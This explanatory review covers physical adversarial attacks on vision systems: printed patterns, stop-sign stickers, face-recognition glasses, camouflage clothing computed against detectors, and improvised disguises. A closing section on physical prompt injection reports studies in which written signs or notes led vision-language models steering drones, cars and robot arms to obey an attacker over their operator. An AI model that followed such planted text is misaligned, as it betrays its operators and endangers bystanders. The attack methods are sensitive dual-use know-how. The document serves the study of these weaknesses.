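average over t of L( f( t(x, p) ) ) + λ N(p)

In this formula, x is the scene, p is the pattern, and t is one set of conditions, such as distance, angle, light and printing error. t(x, p) is the picture a camera would take of the scene and the pattern under those conditions, and f is the model. The loss L is low when the model makes the error the attacker wants. N(p) measures how far the pattern's colours are from colours a printer can produce, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A program simulates a random sample of conditions, changes the pattern slightly to reduce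 the total, and repeats many times.

Suppose the attacker wants to hide a truck from a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5, and uses the detector's confidence as the loss. The table gives the confidence from four views for each of three candidate patterns, ignoring colour.

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Average | Views in which the truck is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
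| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 3 |

An attacker who computed the pattern from the first view alone would choose A over B, because 0.05 is much lower than 0.35. Averaging over the views would lead the attacker to choose B instead, which hides the truck every time.

Pattern C has the lowest average of the three, but it fails in the fourth view, where the detector finds the truck easily. One solution is to count only the confidence above the threshold, which makes the average loss 0.21 for A, zero for B and 0.10 for C. Shrestha and colleagues use a loss of this kind so that the program does no further work on parts of the picture where the model has already failed.

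The penalty for unprintable colours dates from a 2016 attack on face recognition with printed glasses. Researchers usually calculate it from a fixed list of colours, whatever printer they use. Shrestha and colleagues instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted their decals to colours their own printer could produce. This restriction strengthened the attack in simulation against three of six models that label each pixel of a picture, but two of four detectors were more vulnerable to decals with unrestricted colours.

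The physical test showed no sign that the printed decals worked, but the data were compatible with a success rate of up to 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test was too small to show whether the decals worked as well as predicted or not at all.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) notes that expectation over transformation generally requires larger changes to the object when the attack must work under a wider range of conditions. The attack may still fail under conditions that the attacker left out.

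Biton and colleagues develop the pattern on the real object instead of in simulation. They project it onto the object, photograph the result, adjust the pattern and project it again, so the calculation includes the real lighting and camera. In one demonstration, a digitally computed patch, once printed, had no effect on a detector's confidence in identifying a cup, while a pattern developed with the projector hid the cup from the detector completely. The object must stay still during the process, and pale surfaces work better than dark ones.

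### The dispute of 2017

A public argument over whether such attacks threatened cars began in July 2017. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car's camera captures a sign from so many distances and angles that an attack would fail in most frames.

Researchers photographed stop signs from a car and used three existing methods to compute changes that would hide 100 of them from YOLO, a widely used detector. They allowed larger changes than usual to give the attacks a good chance. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from half a metre and 1.5 metres away. Between those distances, the destruction rate, meaning the share of attacks that no longer worked after being printed and photographed, rose from 32 to 86 per cent for the method that takes repeated small steps and from 51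 to 93 per cent for another method.

At the longer distance, the detector found only 28 per cent of even the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of those altered in small steps, so the attack had hardly any measurable effect. In a road test, the team fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made a mistake. In the clearest case, it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. A car that relied on the majority of frames would still have stopped.

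Lu and colleagues also found the opposite effect in some coarser patterns computed against a separate sign-reading model. The destruction rate of one group fell from 70 per cent at half a metre to 22 per cent at 1.5 metres. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, and asked whether anyone could build one that worked at most distances.

OpenAI published a reply within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. Athalye agreed that ordinary altered images fail under small changes of view, but presented images computed to work across a range of scales, rotations and positions. Lu's group had tested attacks designed for a single view, and the failure of those attacks from other views didn't rule out a better attack.

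Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many sides. The model classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16 and as a turtle in two. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso did so in 59 photographs and was classified correctly in 10.

This was strong evidence that changing the view doesn't always defeat an attack. But the turtle simulations varied the camera's distance by only a fifth, while a car that first sees a sign at 50 metres and passes it at 5 covers a tenfold range. The model was also a classifier, which names the main object in a picture without having to locate it first.

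Evtimov and colleagues used posters and stickers to make stop signs that a classifier misread in pictures cropped to the sign. Lu and colleagues responded in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, which centred on the difference between classifiers and detectors. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a detector places its box around the sign a little differently each time, which could disrupt the pattern. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

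Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves reported patterns that deceive both detectors, including on physical objects, although the changes had to be large (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017). Eykholt and colleagues found that the earlier stickers were too weak to fool detectors and developed stronger ones (*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, 2018). *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes its own changes to stop signs as overt and likely to be noticed by most people.

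Lu's group was therefore right about the limits of faint changes computed for one view, but these limits came from the method and could be overcome, as Athalye's group argued. Overcoming them meant allowing changes larger than the small bound ε. Wei and colleagues likewise say that physical attacks on detectors need large changes so that the camera can record them.

An attacker who doesn't have to keep the change small could use much simpler sabotage than a computed pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, and that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs in any case. This is a serious objection to many stop-sign experiments, but it is weaker where a pattern could pass for graffiti or advertising, because people might leave the pattern in place for weeks but would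 probably remove a bag the same day.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Most of these experiments used public models. There was little evidence about commercial cars, and each study tested a single system. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), for example, reported that altered signs consistently misled a commercial system on the road. Wang and colleagues ran the first larger test and presented it at a security conference in February 2025.

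The researchers borrowed or rented four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs; one did both. The researchers recreated three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to hide a sign from recognition systems. They computed each attack using two public models as substitutes for the cars' own systems. They tested all 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute three times each, at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

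The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against models that the attacker had no access to. Poor replication is unlikely to explain the gap, because the recreated attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, against the models they were designed for.

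Both successful attacks were on stop signs and against the same car. Each worked when computed against one public substitute model but failed when computed against the other. FTE, which had the best published record, never worked.

Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still displayed the sign. The researchers call this spatial memorization, because the car stores the sign until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes.

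This makes hiding a sign much harder. If a car gets m separate chances to register the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability fᵢ, then

P(sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

If the system has five chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time at each, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only 3 per cent of the time. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, which needs only one success and would work 97 per cent of the time at the same rate.

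The researchers applied this calculation to outdoor measurements of the three attacks over the last 30 metres before a stop sign. The attacker had full access to the model, the most favourable case for an attack.

| Attack | Published success without access to the model | Successful combinations on commercial cars | Average success across distances, with full access | Estimated success for the whole approach, with full access |
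|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost every time from 20 to 30 metres away but only 10 per cent of the time from 5 to 10 metres. Like pattern C in the truck example, it had a respectable average but also a gap, here at close range, where the car could detect the sign.

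The formula treats the chances as independent, but an attack that works in one second is likely to work in the next. The true rates for a whole approach may therefore be higher than these estimates.

Memorising signs also can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car that didn't memorise signs resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled did memorise them. The commercial models may not share the weaknesses of the public substitutes, but Wang and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial models to check. They could largely rule out stored maps as an explanation, since no map would have contained signs they had just put up on a roof.

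The results are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works one time in three would still fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time. The slow speed also probably helped the cars. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, against about 3 seconds at 35 miles an hour, so it has far more time to detect the sign. Even so, 84 runs without one success are hard to reconcile with published success rates of around 50 per cent.

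The calculation suggests that false signs are the greater danger for such cars, and later work is consistent with this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patches that look like logos or street art to people but that a model classifies as traffic signs. The researchers report that the attack was highly effective against the sign recognition of two commercial vehicles, although they computed the patches without access to either system.

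## Disguises computed against a model

A computed disguise is an adversarial pattern on a real object. One example is a patch that people take for street art but a model classifies as a traffic sign. Researchers have also computed such patterns for glasses, clothing and vehicles.

### Hiding, misnaming and impersonation

A disguise can make a detector miss an object, or make a model assign the object to the wrong class, for example by classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In face recognition, an impersonation attack makes the software identify the wearer as another specific person.

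The detector at the factory gate discards detections that score below 0.6, so a pattern that lowers the truck's score to 0.55 hides the truck. Making the detector report a bus instead is harder, because the pattern must also raise the score for "bus" above 0.6.

Face recognition software typically picks the person with the highest score. If the wearer scores 0.30 and a stranger scores 0.35, the software names the stranger, although neither score is high. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "dodging" for this kind of attack, in which any wrong name is enough. Impersonation is harder because the attacker's chosen target must outscore everyone else the software can name.

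*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) names two drawbacks of disguises compared with a sticker on the lens. The attacker has to alter every object they want the model to misread, and anyone who inspects the object can see the change.

### Glasses, stickers and a cardboard board

Sharif's team attacked face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. Their program changed only the frames' colours, searching for ones that would make the software less likely to recognise the wearer, or more likely to identify the wearer as a chosen person, across many photographs of the wearer at once. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), a later paper from the same group, explains that the program also limited the frames to what an off-the-shelf printer could produce.

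Three of the researchers wore the printed glasses, and each succeeded in at least 80 per cent of attempts at dodging. Success at impersonation varied widely between pairs of faces. One man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87 per cent of the time, while another passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13 per cent of the time. In these tests the researchers had full access to the two models, which they had trained on about 40 pictures per person. One model could recognise 143 people and the other only ten. They also report impersonating people to a commercial system without knowing its internals.

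Road signs are a harder target than a face close to a camera, because distance, angle and light vary much more. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed the RP2 attack for road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. It was one of the three attacks that other researchers later tried on commercial cars. The calculation balanced three goals: making the model read the sign as a specific different sign, keeping the change small, and using colours a printer could reproduce. Athalye's group had only simulated changes in view, but RP2 also used photographs of real signs from different distances and angles. A mask confined the pattern to the parts of the sign that mattered most to the model and shaped it like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers are used to seeing.

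The researchers photographed a stop sign from 15 positions up to 12 metres away. A classifier read the sign with art stickers as a speed-limit sign in all 15 pictures, and the sign with graffiti in 10. They also filmed the sign with art stickers from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and the same classifier made the intended error in 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. A second classifier, tested with stickers designed for it, made the intended error in 12 of 15 pictures and 87.5 per cent of the frames.

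These classifiers always chose the sign with the highest score, however low it was. With the art stickers, the first classifier's highest score was below 0.6 in five of the 15 positions. A system with the gate's threshold would have discarded those five answers, but it wouldn't have reported a stop sign either. The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random instead, the first classifier made the intended error in about 70 per cent of cases and an error of any kind in about 90 per cent.

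People differ in clothes, build and posture, and have no fixed place for a pattern. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, still computed patterns to hide people from a detector. They printed one on a piece of cardboard, about 40 centimetres square, for a person to hold in front of the body.

The researchers targeted YOLOv2, which gives each possible box one score for containing any object and another for each class. One pattern lowered the object score, one lowered the "person" score, and one lowered the product of the two. The researchers pasted the patterns into photographs of pedestrians and counted how many pedestrians the detector still found.

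| Pattern pasted onto each person | People still found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 78% |
| Computed to lower the product | 39% |
| Computed to lower the object score | 26% |

The figure is 100 per cent because the researchers used YOLOv2's own detections as the list of people to find, so it doesn't show that the detector found everybody in the photographs. They also noticed that a pattern that lowers the "person" score tends to raise the score of something else. One pattern meant to hide a person came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

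On video, the printed board seemed to work well as long as its holder kept it in the right position, but Thys and colleagues gave no success rate for it. The 26 per cent figure comes entirely from images with the pattern pasted in digitally.

### Computing a pattern on a rendered body

A board stops working when its holder turns sideways, so later researchers spread their patterns over whole garments. Cloth folds and stretches as the wearer moves, and one group simulated this for a printed T-shirt. Another group repeated its pattern across the fabric so that part of it would face a camera on any side.

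Current methods compute the pattern on a three-dimensional digital person. The pattern starts as a flat image, and a texture map assigns each of its points to a point on the person's shirt or trousers. The program then renders the person from a random angle and distance, adjusts the light, and adds a street scene as the background. A detector processes the picture and returns a confidence score for the person.

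Because the program can trace every step of the calculation backwards, it can work out how a small change to any part of the flat pattern would have altered the score for that angle and lighting. It makes the changes that lower the score, then repeats the process with another view. Researchers average over conditions in the same way for flat patches, but with simple stretching and rotation instead of the geometry of a body.

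Wang, Long and colleagues used this method to compute a camouflage outfit (*AdvTiles*, August 2026). Its pattern is a grid of small tiles, each containing patches of a few camouflage colours. The program adjusts the shapes within the tiles and chooses which tile goes into each cell of the grid.

Each cell must hold one whole tile, so the program can't make a small change and test whether the score improves. The researchers therefore render the picture with one tile in each cell, but calculate the improvement as if each cell held a weighted mixture of all the tiles. The calculation also favours neighbouring tiles whose edges match, which makes the result look more like ordinary camouflage.

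### AdvTiles in simulation and on film

The most detailed results come from simulation. The researchers tested their pattern and several older ones on a rendered person in front of street scenes in sun, rain, dusk and darkness, using YOLOv5, the same detector they had used to compute their pattern. They also repeated the older patterns to cover all the clothing.

| Pattern | Attack success rate in its original form | Attack success rate covering all the clothing |
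|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch (Thys and colleagues' pattern) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5% |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8% |

AdvTiles comes first, but its lead over AdvReal and AdvTexture shrinks to 0.3 and 0.6 points once those patterns cover the same area. These differences are smaller than the variation the paper reports for the older patterns, so covering the whole body seems to affect detection more than the design of the tiles does. AdvTiles leads AdvCaT, the other pattern that imitates camouflage, by 24 points, so its main benefit is combining a high success rate with a fairly ordinary appearance.

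The paper's headline figure is an average attack success rate of 86.2 per cent across several detectors. It appears only in the abstract, and the paper doesn't explain which tests went into it.

A detector may still report people even when a disguise has a high success rate. In the YOLOv5 test, only about a quarter of the detector's reports of people were correct when the figure wore AdvTiles. The published averages imply that, for every 1,000 disguised figures, the detector correctly found about 25 and made roughly 76 false reports of people. With random camouflage, it found about 870 and made about 20 false reports. The paper doesn't report where in the picture the false detections were. If they were close to the disguised person, an alarm at the gate would still go off, and a false report would lead a reviewer to the picture with the person in it.

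AdvTiles became less effective with distance, again in simulation, hiding the figure 95.9 per cent of the time at 3 metres and 60.8 per cent at 9 metres. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8 to 32.2 per cent over the same range, because the detector missed more distant people in any case. If AdvTiles also hid every figure that random camouflage hid, it hid about 95 per cent of the figures that random camouflage did not hide at 3 metres, but only about 42 per cent at 9 metres. Many security cameras watch people from more than 9 metres away.

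The researchers then made real clothing and filmed people wearing AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. They report that AdvTiles succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles, while AdvCaT's success rate varied widely with the angle and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is better evidence than Thys's team had for their board, because it compares the designs with ordinary camouflage and covers a full turn of the body. But the main text gives neither an overall success rate nor a frame count for the filmed tests, so it is hard to tell how far they confirm the simulation.

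### Voronoi camouflage

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, a June 2026 study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, restricts the pattern even more. To draw a Voronoi diagram, a program scatters points over a sheet and gives every spot the colour of the nearest point, which divides the sheet into straight-edged patches like those of some military camouflage. The researchers took the colours from existing camouflage palettes, kept them fixed, and let their program move only the points.

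The test pictures show rendered people, but the program fills the clothed areas with the flat pattern instead of wrapping it around a three-dimensional body, so the pattern doesn't bend with an arm or shrink at the edge of the body. The study includes no printed clothing or filmed test, and the researchers explicitly do not claim that the pattern would hide anybody in the real world.

They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most people, draws accurate boxes around them and makes few false reports. They compared the computed patterns with Voronoi patterns that had the same colours but randomly placed points. With the night palette, average precision was 0.70 for random patterns and 0.26 for computed ones. The drops with the other four palettes were 0.32 to 0.36. When the researchers pasted the patterns onto people as patches, average precision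 fell by only 0.02 to 0.06, which again suggests that the pattern has to cover a large area.

Colour mattered as much as shape. When the researchers kept a computed pattern's shapes but changed its palette, the pattern worked no better than a random one. Changing a single colour had less effect, but in the example they tested it could still raise the detector's average precision by about 0.17. This could be a serious problem for real clothing, because dyes fade and the colours in a picture depend on the light and the camera.

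A program can put a pattern on a digital truck just as it can on a digital person's clothes. Rigid panels are easier to simulate than cloth, but a camera may see a truck from much further away. The Fraunhofer paper describes one such method, the Dense Proposals Attack, which covers a whole vehicle with a pattern meant to work from many viewpoints and in different light. Its designers demonstrated it on a 3D-printed vehicle, and the Fraunhofer researchers think its patterns look suspicious.

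### From one model to another

The highest success rates in this research come from testing a pattern against the same model used to compute it. The pattern may exploit a peculiarity that other models don't have, just as a pattern computed for one view may fail from another. Researchers say a pattern transfers if it also works against a model that wasn't used to compute it.

AdvTiles tested transfer among ten detectors in simulation. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time against YOLOv5, 63.2 per cent against YOLO26 and 97.2 per cent against FCOS, which has a different design. These are the paper's selected examples of good transfer, not averages. The FCOS figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often that detector misses people in random camouflage, because a weak detector would produce a high success rate even if nothing had transferred.

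The Fraunhofer researchers did make this comparison for each detector. They computed their patterns against one version of YOLOv10 and tested them on several versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. Average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, with drops ranging from 0.18 to 0.51 across the models. All the models belong to the YOLO family and were trained on the same images, so the test doesn't show whether the patterns would work against a detector with a different design or training.

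Thys and colleagues reported that their patterns transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, whose design differs from YOLO's. They also found that a pattern would transfer worse if it relied on a class that the other model lacked. For example, a pattern that hides a person by looking like a teddy bear may not work on a model that wasn't trained to recognise teddy bears. They suggested computing a pattern against several designs at once, which should favour weaknesses that the designs share.

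Stickers computed against public models mostly failed on commercial cars. Nobody has run a comparable test of computed clothing against a range of commercial security cameras, so the transfer rates between public detectors may greatly overstate how well the clothing would work against those cameras.

### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

A disguise's success rate depends heavily on the test, as Thys's pattern shows. In the original paper, the pattern hid about 74 per cent of people, compared with 13 per cent for random noise. In the AdvTiles test, the same pattern hid 12.6 per cent, slightly less than random camouflage. The newer test used a different detector and different pictures, and showed the figure from all sides, whereas in the original test the pattern was pasted squarely onto the middle of each person.

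Papers also count different things as success, as the table shows.

| Disguise | What counted as success | How the researchers tested it | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed glasses | The software names somebody else | Three people wearing the glasses | At least 80% | The models named people correctly in about 97% of ordinary test pictures |
| Stickers on a stop sign | The model reads one chosen speed limit | Filmed from a car, cropped by hand | 84.8% | The model read the clean sign correctly in every frame |
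| Held pattern | The detector doesn't find the person | Pasted into photographs | 74% | 13% with random noise |
| AdvTiles | The detector doesn't find the person | Rendered person | 97.5% | 12.8% with random camouflage |
| Voronoi camouflage, night palette | Average precision falls | Flat pattern filled into rendered clothing | From 0.70 to 0.26 | The 0.70 is for a random pattern |

The sticker test used the strictest definition of success, because reading the stop sign as a yield sign would have counted as a failure. Eykholt and colleagues also excluded pictures in which the model misread the clean sign from the same position. Many later studies don't exclude such pictures, so their success counts include errors that the detector would have made anyway.

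Success rates can be hard to compare even within one paper. In the main AdvTiles test, random camouflage hid the figure 12.8 per cent of the time. In the separate test of viewing angles, it did so between 14.1 and 49.3 per cent of the time, depending on the angle. An attack that succeeded 50 per cent of the time would look impressive compared with 12.8 per cent but nearly useless compared with 49.3 per cent.

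### Written signs that a model takes as instructions

A vision-language model accepts pictures and text and answers in text. Some developers use such models to plan the actions of robots, drones and cars, because the models can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Unlike ordinary detectors, these models can also read, so an attacker can put up a sign that the model treats as an instruction.

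The model receives the operator's instruction as text and the words on the sign as part of the picture. It converts both into the same kind of internal data before it composes an answer, and it doesn't reliably distinguish the operator's words from a stranger's. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this weakness prompt injection. Unlike a model misled by a computed pattern, a model misled by a sign reads it correctly, as any passer-by who knows the language could, but mistakenly treats the words as instructions.

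Early experiments added the words to image files. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, drew instructions on pictures and made GPT-4V abandon its task for another in 15.8 per cent of cases. They found that the attack needs a model that reads and follows instructions well, so improving these abilities could make a model easier to misdirect. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, notes that research on signs in real surroundings is still limited.

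In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs against models that chose a landing site for a drone, identified a car for a drone to follow, or gave driving commands. They assumed the attacker knew the machine's task and the standing instructions in its software, and could query the model but not inspect its internals. A language model proposed wordings, and a program then searched for the combination of words and colours that worked across several pictures.

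The table gives their results for pictures not used in this search and for printed signs in front of a small robot car. Each figure is the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing place | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
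| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so its success rates overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign added only about 18 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability, which fits the earlier finding about GPT-4V.

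In the robot tests, another robot blocked the way, and the correct command was to stop. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to drive on. The researchers calculated the success rates from photographs taken in front of the robot, so the rates measure wrong commands, not crashes. For the pictures without an attack, they removed the sign and whatever carried it. They did not test a harmless sign in the same place, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the words.

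The words mattered more than the colours in all three simulated tasks, with both models. When GPT-4o chose a landing place, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded in 6.3 per cent of cases, and plain signs with suitable words in 25.5 per cent. Optimising both raised the success rate to 72.75 per cent. Signs designed for a single view worked better in that view, at 84.35 per cent, but their success rate fell to 48.44 per cent in new pictures. The rate for signs designed for several views stayed at about 71 per cent, so averaging over views helps written signs as it does printed patterns.

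*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70 to 98 per cent in simulated surroundings, even though the attacker had no access to the model and did not know the user's question. In a simulated flight, a drone that had always chosen the safe roof landed on the dangerous one in 92 per cent of runs once that roof had a sign on it.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (August 2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues photographed a table holding fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a paper note below the baskets, and asked models where a robot arm should put the fruit. Notes with an attacker's instruction succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction, a control that the robot-car tests lacked, never produced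 the attacker's result.

Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked, while those that appeared to come from somebody in authority worked between 57 and 80 per cent of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini's error rate rose from 21.3 per cent when the operator's command to the robot simply named the right basket to 41.2 per cent when it set out the full sorting rule, apparently because a note could then replace that rule with another.

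In 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its decision mentioned the note. This suggests that the models detected the words and gave them priority over the operator's command, although a written explanation doesn't prove what caused a decision. Qwen seems to have resisted mainly because it failed to detect the notes, so a more conspicuous note might work better on it.

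The study had 5,670 trials, but these were ten repetitions each of 567 combinations of model, note, command and table layout, and no robot moved. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer models.

When Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the text in the pictures before the models received them, no attack succeeded. But a robot that can't read would also miss the labels on medicine and food. Burbano and colleagues make a similar point about driverless cars, which already struggle when workers use signs to give safety-critical information.

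## Disguises improvised without a model

Computing a disguise requires a model to compute it against, a program and usually a good printer. People can improvise one without any of these, using whatever is at hand, such as paint, old tyres or a cardboard box, to make an object look unlike the images they guess a detector learned from.

### Why an unfamiliar appearance lowers the score

Suppose, as a great simplification, that a detector gives points for a few features of a truck. It adds the points to a total s and turns the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

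score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The table compares two hypothetical detectors of this kind. Stripes cover the truck's green paint and break up its outline, so a striped truck scores no points for color or outline.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3 | −3 |
| Wheels | +2 | +3.5 |
| Outline | +2 | +2 |
| Green paint | +1.5 | 0 |
| Road underneath | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Score for a plain truck | 0.95 | 0.95 |
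| Score for a striped truck | 0.38 | 0.73 |

At the factory gate's threshold of 0.6, detector A misses the striped truck but detector B still raises the alarm, even though both gave the plain truck the same score.

A real detector has millions of internal settings instead of a short list of features, so even its developers would have to test a striped truck to find out what score it gets. The painter usually can't run that test because they have no access to the detector.

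In the tests of computed patterns, random noise and random camouflage usually did little to hide a person. But public detectors are trained on photographs of people in all sorts of clothes, so an odd shirt is not very different from what they were trained on. A military detector trained mostly on pictures of green trucks may be affected more by a striped one.

High contrast can also disrupt the step in which a detector locates an object. *SeamCam* (2026), which proposes a measure of animal camouflage, describes how bold markings break up an animal's outline, so that the detector's boxes miss the animal or drift onto parts of the background with the same pattern. A striped truck on an open road has no matching background, so it can benefit only from the broken outline.

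### Somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a system for detecting people who approach a squad of soldiers. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded.

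Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre about the test, said the system had learned to detect people walking. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), he added that a human would easily have seen through the tricks.

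The somersaults are the best evidence of a gap in the training data, because they left the Marines' bodies in full view and changed only how they moved. The box is weaker evidence because it left little or nothing of a person for a detector to find. An onlooker would have had to work out that boxes don't normally cross a field, though Root could also hear the two Marines giggling, which would have made them easier for him to notice.

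Root's account gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day, so the system may have been poor at detecting people in general. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do by 2023. Developers could add somersaults to the training data, but only if they anticipated that tactic.

### Make-up against one face detector

The artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles that kept software from finding a face. The project began in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey (2011) set out to defeat machine vision while leaving the wearer visible to people. The designs are a borderline case of improvisation, because he had studied the detector he wanted to defeat.

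That detector was the Viola-Jones cascade, which moves a small window across the picture and checks whether each part looks like a face. Each check, called a feature, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. In most faces, for example, the eyes are darker than the cheeks. *Face Detection using Haar Cascades*, a guide from the free vision software library OpenCV, explains that the original detector had more than 6,000 features in 38 stages, with one in the first stage and ten in the second. The detector discards a window if it fails any stage, so it checks only about ten features per window on average.

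This made the detector fast, but it also meant a disguise only had to make a face fail one of the 38 stages. A dark shape on a cheek could reverse a brightness comparison that an early stage depended on, and the detector would stop before checking the features that still looked like a face.

Harvey writes that the security industry gradually dropped this detector between about 2013 and 2016, and that his looks from 2010 to 2013 are therefore "no longer active". He says the whole industry had relied on it, so one weakness affected everybody. In 2020 he made two new looks to counter neural-network face recognition. These networks weigh many features together instead of rejecting a face at the first failed check, and their training pictures usually include beards, glasses and make-up, so there is no particular reason to expect a look that defeated the old cascade to work on them.

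### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellites photographed Russian Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 air base with old tyres on their wings and fuselages. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, recalls that his publication, The War Zone, was the first to suggest that the tyres might stop some missiles from matching their camera's picture to stored images of the target. The tyres may also have been meant to limit damage from nearby explosions, according to Kiến Thức's *Tàu chiến Nga sơn ngụy trang thành tòa nhà*.

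Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up the tyres in September 2024 during a discussion of AI models and their data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", which suggests she knew of others she couldn't discuss.

Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) goes further, reporting that US officials confirmed that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. But Moore was talking about computer vision models in general, and she didn't name a missile or say how often one had missed. A missile that steers to stored coordinates could also hit a parked bomber without recognising it.

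### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, Ukrainian channels published pictures of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes. Newdick describes two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with fairly straight lines like a zebra's and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. He couldn't tell whether the painters had also used black or had only put white over the usual dark green.

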